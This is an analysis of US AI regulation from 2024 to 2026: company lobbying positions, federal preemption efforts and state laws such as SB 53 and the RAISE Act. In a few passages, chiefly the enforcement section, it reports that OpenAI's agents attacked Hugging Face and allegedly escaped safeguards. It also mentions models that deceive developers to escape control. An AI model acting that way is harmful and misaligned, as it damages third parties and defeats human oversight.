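Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing system that September, but Congress never came close to enacting such a system, so OpenAI never had to defend the idea when it had a real chance of becoming law. By May 2025 Altman seemed to have abandoned it, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

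### Positions on actual bills

The first serious test came in California in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks, although no comparable federal bill was near passage. That summer OpenAI endorsed three Senate bills that would have written the federal AI Safety Institute into law and supported AI research and education, but none would have imposed safety duties on OpenAI.

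Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have applied to his own company, xAI. Anthropic at first asked legislators to weaken the bill, including by removing a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill.

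OpenAI and Anthropic moved further apart in 2025, then somewhat closer in 2026.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it | Sought changes, then gave it qualified support |
| Advice on the White House's AI Action Plan (March 2025) | Asked for relief from state AI laws | Asked for federal testing of models for national security risks |
| SB 53 (2025) | Asked California to count federal or European commitments as compliance | Endorsed it |
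| Federal safety rules (2026) | Called for mandatory national requirements | Proposed mandatory testing and a power to block releases |

In a March 2025 submission to the government, OpenAI proposed that developers cooperate voluntarily with federal officials in return for protection from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. OpenAI would have avoided state rules without accepting any binding federal duty. Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

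Anthropic could support SB 53 without changing much, because it already published the kind of safety plan that the bill requires. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company also helped to pass transparency laws in New York and Illinois. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how AI's dangers would appear, so stricter laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. This is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, which Amodei cites by name.

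By June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to regulate. The legislative proposal that Anthropic published with his essay would require outside testers to examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. It would also let the government block models that posed unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described these ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

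Anthropic had now proposed a system close to the one Altman had recommended in 2023 and rejected in 2025. It also asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models, with no such safeguards.

OpenAI also changed its position again. In early September, it published a long statement in favour of mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting some state legislation, according to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

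### Asking for predictable rules

The executives who complained to Politico in June 2026 about ad hoc federal restrictions mostly wanted limits on what officials could do to them, rather than the agency Altman had proposed. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said there was a "real need for a formal process" and that the industry was preparing a coordinated push for a framework, set by executive order or statute. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive expected the administration to return to the voluntary vetting it had first described.

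A predictable but voluntary process would satisfy that complaint without imposing new duties on developers, so the industry's renewed requests for rules are weak evidence that it had come to want strict ones. Some companies avoided even pressing for clarity because they feared the White House would retaliate with export controls, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

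### The calls to slow down

That same month Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its peers worldwide agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. It had filed to go public only days earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed a letter arguing that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). Dean Ball, the former Trump official, signed it too. He had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than in mid-2026, according to a comment reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

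On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He wanted leading developers to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. He also wanted the United States and other democracies to help developers coordinate, and eventually to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman and Musk supported him that day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours between the first statement and the last.

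Amodei had foreseen a legal problem. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to improve products more slowly could violate it. He wrote that the government did not need to join the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work.

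Six days after the essay appeared, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, in federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make users' subscriptions less valuable. They seek to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

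The plaintiffs built their complaint from the executives' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Those statements may not be enough, because competitors can say similar things in public without agreeing to do anything. Altman's remark about not waiting concerned giving people confidence in safety, which doesn't necessarily require slower development. Still, rivals rarely endorse a plan to restrain their own products within hours of one another, and an agreement can be illegal even if it is made in public.

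The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, so this concession keeps the case focused on private coordination. Each company could slow down alone and risk falling behind, but they could not safely agree to slow down together without official help. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and claimed that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "conspiracy". His refusal was still a form of deference, because it left the pace of development to each company's judgement even though the companies had asked for regulation.

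### Four explanations

Executives can have mixed motives, and outsiders can't observe them directly. But four common explanations for these appeals lead to different expectations about what a company will do when a bill appears:

- Sincere concern: it supports a bill that would cost it money or delay its products, even if its rivals gain.
- Raising rivals' costs: it prefers rules that weigh more heavily on competitors, and resists exemptions for small ones.
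- One weak federal law: it supports national rules on condition that they displace stronger state laws.
- Buying time: it endorses regulation in principle but finds fault with each bill that might pass.

The best sign that a company sincerely wants regulation is its support for a specific bill that would burden it, while that bill could still pass.

Facebook's record fits the last explanation best, though the second also explains some of it. OpenAI's record from 2024 to 2025 fits the preference for one weak federal law, since it opposed a demanding state bill and then asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. Its September 2026 statement suggests otherwise, but supporting "state legislation" in general is much easier than supporting a bill like SB 1047.

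Critics most often accuse Anthropic of trying to raise its rivals' costs. David Sacks argues that Anthropic exaggerates AI's dangers to obtain rules that only it can easily follow, and *Anthropic Armageddon*, a July 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar charge. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. SB 53, for example, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei has said that Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption.

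The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups. It is a weaker answer for a company just above the threshold, because Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, could absorb compliance costs far more easily. A slowdown could also preserve the leading company's advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed the slowdown, and doubts that the industry should police itself even if his concern is genuine. Yet Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, also endorsed it. Their support is hard to explain as an attempt to protect a lead, but easier to explain if they expected nothing to come of the proposal.

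A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its essays. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a delay in training in November. OpenAI had paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face in July, but any company would have had security and legal reasons to do that. A company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, which it can't do with a law.

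Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 probably comes closest to a costly test of a company's support for regulation, because the bill reached the governor and would have exposed the company to state lawsuits. But Anthropic had first helped weaken the bill. Its 2026 proposal would cost it more, since officials could keep its most valuable models off the market. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed that proposal with principles for legislation. But no such law was close to passing, so Anthropic could ask for one with little risk of having to obey it soon.

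## Federal attempts to block state AI laws

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to override state AI laws. Two months later, House Republicans tried to do so, although Congress had not written any federal rules to replace those laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law specific to AI, including laws already in force. States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like anything else, and laws that made AI easier to deploy. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the provision and would have voted no.

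Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes measures with no real effect on federal money. A flat ban on state AI laws would probably have been excluded, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote it to require states that wanted broadband grants to stop enforcing those laws. Senators argued over whether a state that refused would lose only its share of a new $500 million fund or also money from the existing broadband programme, which TechInformed puts at $42.45 billion.

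Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some child safety laws. Blackburn abandoned the compromise within about a day and backed an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted that amendment on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once his deal had collapsed, and senators who privately liked the idea had nothing to gain by voting for it when it was sure to fail. House Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, but failed after what SiliconANGLE (2026) described as broad bipartisan pushback.

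### The order of December 2025

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed on 11 December, relied on lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
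- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose some broadband money, broadly what was left after paying to build networks, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the money.
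- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

The broadband condition closely resembled the one senators had rejected five months earlier. Of the four measures, only the disclosure standard could have replaced a state duty with a federal one, and the commission had to consider it but not to adopt it.

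Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The order barred the draft from overriding state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI, but it set no such limits on the task force's lawsuits.

### The March 2026 recommendations

The White House published the advisers' proposal, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 20 March. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI, but they could not regulate AI development, which the White House called inherently interstate, or penalise developers when somebody else used a model to break the law. The second limit would give developers a protection somewhat like Section 230.

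The measures proposed for Congress to enact in place of state law varied by subject. Services that children were likely to use would have to check ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The White House proposed no duties for developers of frontier models. It wanted national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand the models and to consult the companies about any concerns, and it opposed a new federal body to write AI rules.

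For catastrophic risks, then, the recommendations amounted to limiting state regulation without imposing any federal safety duties. This fits the view that Washington is repeating the deference it showed internet platforms.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress offered more in return for blocking state laws. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but let them regulate use and deployment. It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million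 a day for violations.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the text did not distinguish this from preempting them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft's frontier-model sections borrowed heavily from those three states, and that two of them would expire after three years.

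The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, presented the framework as cooperative federalism, modeled on the 1998 children's privacy law and the Clean Air Act. State attorneys general could receive developers' confidential reports and help enforce the federal standard, but states couldn't set a stricter one. The Clean Air Act is an awkward example for that restriction, because it generally lets states set stricter limits on factories and power plants, and lets California seek permission to set stricter ones for cars.

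Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, liked its focus on catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That is a good test, and the next version came closer to meeting it.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026) on 23 July. The bill would prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws.

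The federal duties would increase with the size of the developer, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when deploying it. A company that also had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. Once its revenue exceeded $5 billion and its spending $10 billion, it would have to hire a federally licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records at any time.

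The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a fresh finding. Developers could challenge orders in court. No federal official could use any other procedure to restrict a model on those grounds. That limit might have prevented the kind of improvised restriction that Anthropic faced that June.

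The FRONTIER Act does fairly well by Steinhauser's test. Of the three states, only Illinois required outside audits, so the bill would extend that duty to large developers nationwide. The bill is weaker on whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that an employee could report a danger through the bill's confidential channel and then lose their job, because the sponsors had dropped the June draft's protections against retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* faults the bill on both whistleblowers and preemption. The bar on state laws is narrower than in June, but Trahan's summary gives it no expiry date.

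Senate negotiators were considering a stronger federal law that would still override state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing legally requiring developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could appeal to a federal court. Days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media urged the Senate to set strong minimum standards and let states go further. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards".

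House sponsors moved towards that position after the November elections. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, which would make federal law a floor, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The same day Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, backed by civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

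The election probably made Democrats less willing to give up state power in exchange for a federal law. The election can't be the whole explanation, because advocacy groups had been running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state since June, and a Republican joined the SAFE AI Act.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Congress has enacted none of these measures. The moratorium failed in the Senate, the December 2025 order is an instruction to federal agencies, and the March recommendations are still a request. Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act only as a draft and developed the FRONTIER Act from it, which the House has not passed. Trahan has not yet released her revised text. The SAFE AI Act is an outline, and its sponsors are seeking comments on it. The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

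Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the election result could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Trump has asked for a standard that states can't exceed. One that sets only a minimum would still need his signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Democrats who want binding duties in 2027 may therefore have to decide how much state power they would give up in exchange.

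### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act. Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, cited it as a precedent in 2024 when he proposed a "learning period" for AI. Congress passed the act in October 1998, a year after the Clinton White House announced its opposition to new state taxes on electronic commerce.

For three years, the act barred states and local governments from taxing internet access fees. It also barred multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. For example, two states could not both tax the same online sale without giving credit for the other's tax, and a state could not tax an online purchase more heavily than the same purchase in a shop. Ordinary sales taxes could still apply to goods bought online, although a separate Supreme Court rule made them hard to collect from out-of-state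 sellers until 2018.

States that taxed internet access before October 1998 could continue to do so. Congress also created a 19-member commission to study the subject. The commission reported in 2000, but its members could not reach the two-thirds majority needed for formal recommendations on the main questions.

Congress extended the ban in 2001, 2004 and 2007, the first two times after it had already lapsed. It passed several short extensions in 2014 and 2015, then made the ban permanent in February 2016 as part of a trade law. Seven states, including Texas and Ohio, were still using the exception for older taxes and had to stop by the end of June 2020.

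| | Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) | House moratorium (2025) | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Tax internet access, or impose multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce | Enforce almost any law specific to AI | Regulate the development of AI models | Add duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
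| For how long | Three years, later made permanent | Ten years | Three years | No expiry date in the sponsor's summary |
| Older state laws | Existing access taxes survived | Suspended | Displaced if they regulated development | Aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois |
| What replaced state power | A study commission | Nothing | Federal safety duties, mostly for three years | Federal safety duties, audits and emergency orders |

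The 1998 act is a reasonable precedent for Congress telling states to leave a young industry alone for a while, but a much weaker one for a broad ban on regulation. The act took away a source of state revenue but left intact states' powers over fraud, privacy and dangerous products. California passed its data breach notification law in 2002 and its consumer privacy law in 2018, both while the tax ban was in force. Under a rule like the House's 2025 moratorium, California could have passed similar laws specific to AI but could not have enforced them.

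Wrongly suspending state safety rules could also do more lasting harm than wrongly banning taxes on internet access. States could replace the lost tax revenue in other ways, but people may suffer injuries that no later law can undo. The 1998 act needed no federal substitute because nobody depended on access taxes for protection, whereas a ban on state safety rules creates a gap unless Congress fills it.

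Critics have more reason to worry about the act's renewals. Congress justified a three-year pause partly because the internet was young, yet made it permanent when Google and Facebook were among the world's most valuable companies. By then companies and customers relied on the ban, and few legislators wanted to vote for what opponents would call an internet tax. A three-year bar on state AI laws could gain supporters in the same way. The main federal duties in the June draft would last for a similar term, but a later Congress could renew the bar and let the duties lapse.

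The history doesn't prove that this would happen. Tax-free internet access was popular, while voters in 2026 wanted more regulation of AI, so a vote to extend a ban on state AI rules could be much harder to defend. Expiry dates also gave Congress several chances to revise the tax ban, and it used some to change which services the ban covered. Such chances are useful, but they don't guarantee that power will return to the states.

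### One national rule or fifty

The best argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains a frontier model once and offers it nationwide, so a California rule on training also affects customers in Texas, who don't elect California's legislators. The White House's claim that AI development is inherently interstate is persuasive for rules on training, but much less so for rules on how a school or an employer uses AI within one state.

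Trump's December order also argued that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorses a single standard on economic and geopolitical grounds. But frontier safety laws that exempt start-ups, as California's SB 53 does, place little burden on them. Start-ups are more likely to face differing state rules on chatbots or on AI in hiring, most of which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place. The bill would give the most uniformity to large developers, which can best afford to comply with several laws.

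States have also supplied much of the content of the federal bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared American and foreign approaches up to June 2026, describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" because they are testing different kinds of AI law. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Obernolte and Trahan would have had far fewer examples to borrow from.

Under a federal floor, companies may face conflicting rules in different states, a drawback the floor's supporters tend to play down. A ceiling avoids this, but it works well only if federal officials can tighten it as the technology changes. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. But according to Trahan's July summary, officials could only raise the computing power, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which companies are covered, and so could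 only reduce the number covered. If a developer found a way to train a dangerous model with less than 10²⁶ operations, Commerce could not extend the duties to it. A state might be able to, depending on how courts read "frontier AI" in the clause that displaces state law.

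## State legislatures and attorneys general as regulators

States used the powers that these federal bills would limit to create most of the binding internet privacy law that American adults had in the platform era. California and Illinois both passed privacy laws, so the deference to platforms was mainly federal. Even so, a state law could take many years to change a large company's conduct.

### Four early privacy laws

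In April 2002 hackers broke into a California state computer system that held payroll records on about 265,000 public employees, who heard about it only weeks later. That September the state passed the country's first breach notification law, which requires organisations to tell Californians when an intruder may have obtained their unencrypted personal data. The law took effect in July 2003. Its first big test came in February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. No other state required a warning, and ChoicePoint notified roughly 110,000 people outside California only after attorneys general protested. By 2018 every state had a similar law, though Congress has never passed a general one.

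California's Online Privacy Protection Act, in force from July 2004, required commercial websites to post a privacy policy conspicuously and follow it, but did not limit what data they collected. Google did not link to its policy from its home page until July 2008, after privacy groups accused it of breaking the law. Many mobile apps still had no policy in 2012, when Attorney General Kamala Harris persuaded Apple, Google and four other companies to give apps a place to post one in their app stores.

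Illinois went further in 2008 with its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint or a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or intentionally. Legislators were responding to the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a payments company that might have sold its customers' fingerprints. But in 2010 Facebook began suggesting names for the faces in users' photos, and in 2015 three Illinois users sued. Facebook agreed to pay $550 million in January 2020, then raised the offer to $650 million after the judge doubted that the first sum was enough. In November 2021 the company announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion face templates. Both the lawsuit and a 2019 federal settlement that restricted Facebook's use of face recognition contributed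 to that decision.

Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it, and that office did not sue Facebook's parent, Meta, until 2022. Texas collected far more, $1.4 billion in 2024, but the private right to sue had let people take Facebook to court seven years sooner.

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 let residents see their data, delete it and stop companies from selling it. Legislators passed it within days because a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had gathered enough signatures to put a stricter version on the ballot and offered to withdraw it. Before the act took effect in January 2020, Microsoft promised to extend its main rights to all Americans. Facebook told advertisers that its web tracking did not need to change. California announced its first penalty under the act, against Sephora, more than four years after the governor signed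 it.

The breach law probably worked fastest because it required one visible act, notifying people, after a breach. Anyone could see that ChoicePoint had warned Californians but not Texans. Enforcing the Illinois law depended on someone noticing what Facebook's software did, suing, and surviving an appeal.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

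SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security.

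Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended basing policy on evidence and making AI systems more transparent, and SB 53 builds on it, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The law firm Kilpatrick (2025) notes that SB 53 left out the first bill's compulsory audits and "kill-switch". But it kept the size threshold, so Newsom's main objection to the first bill also applies to the one he signed.

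SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework but requires it to follow what it has published. The law also protects employees who report dangers and lets them sue over retaliation (Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*), but it gives no one else a new right to sue.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. She complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements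 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments brought it close to California's law. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the result "narrower and less punitive". The bill's author, Assemblyman Alex Bores, later became a target of industry-funded election spending.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amendments on 27 March 2026 |
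| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Essentially the same companies |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, and regularly send the state an assessment of risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework, and file disclosures with the state |
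| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who oversees it | Attorney General, with reports going to the Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. At its August 2026 rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. SB 1047 would have capped a first penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and that cap would have been at least $10 million for any model the bill covered. But California can count several violations separately, and a company publicly found to have broken its own safety plan could lose more money from departing customers than from the fine.

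### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards its own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence. A law that lets companies write their own rules will produce many disputes like this one, and a company that wrote an unclear rule can usually interpret it in its own favor.

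The watchdog's next accusation is easier to check. In May OpenAI published a framework promising to assess each new model for four dangers, including loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three for each. It then released three models without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did publish evaluations under an older framework, which includes no assessment of loss of control. The company told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. The Attorney General's office had declined in February to confirm or deny any investigation, and by early December 2026 it had apparently announced no penalty under SB 53.

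California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, mainly under the state's long-standing unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. The suit followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesman's reply that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

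The reporting duty in SB 53 might not have covered the attack. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, though it also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. Unfair competition law has no such threshold. Florida's attorney general had also sued OpenAI without a frontier AI law, so states without one can still act against a developer.

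Charity law gave two states another way to influence OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, not to oppose its plan to restructure. That September, after the deaths of some ChatGPT users, they told its board that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices" (quoted by MLex). They let the restructuring proceed in October on conditions that included a safety committee with power to halt a release. That power was stronger than any in SB 53, but it depended on OpenAI's unusual history.

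### Colorado's law and xAI's lawsuit

Colorado tried to regulate a different problem, algorithmic discrimination. Its 2024 law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent it. Employers would have needed risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Legislators had already postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026.

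On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's AI Act. It argued that the law would force developers to change their models' outputs to suit the state's views, in breach of the First Amendment. It also brought claims based on due process, equal protection and the limits on state interference with interstate commerce (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*, 2026). The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

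The Justice Department's intervention in xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law was its first against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The nearest internet precedent is the department's 2018 suit against California's net neutrality law, which regulated internet providers, not platforms.

Colorado offered little resistance to xAI's lawsuit. Its attorney general, Phil Weiser, was already sceptical of the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. He joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, which a magistrate judge granted on 27 April. The order bars Colorado from penalising violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the two weeks after the ruling (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI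 Seeks Injunction* (2026)).

On 14 May Colorado repealed its AI law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law resembles a proposal that a state working group published on 17 March, which focused on transparency and notice instead of the old law's compliance programmes. The proposal came three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit did not prompt the move away from the old law, though it may have hurried the legislature (Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026)).

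Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October and that the lawsuit was continuing, even though the law that prompted it was no longer in place. Weiser held a hearing on draft rules that month, where business groups complained that they would have too little time to comply. No court has decided whether the original law was constitutional, so other states have learned little about what they may do.

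xAI did worse in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that make realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company sued in July 2026, days before the ban took effect. In September the judge refused to block it, mostly because xAI had waited so long and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

### Years to the first law

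States moved much faster against AI developers than against platforms, whichever starting date is used.

| | Platforms | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opened to the public | Facebook, September 2006 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| First state rules on conduct aimed at the largest companies | Florida's law on content moderation, May 2021 | California's SB 53, September 2025 |
| Time since public opening | 14 years 8 months | 2 years 10 months |
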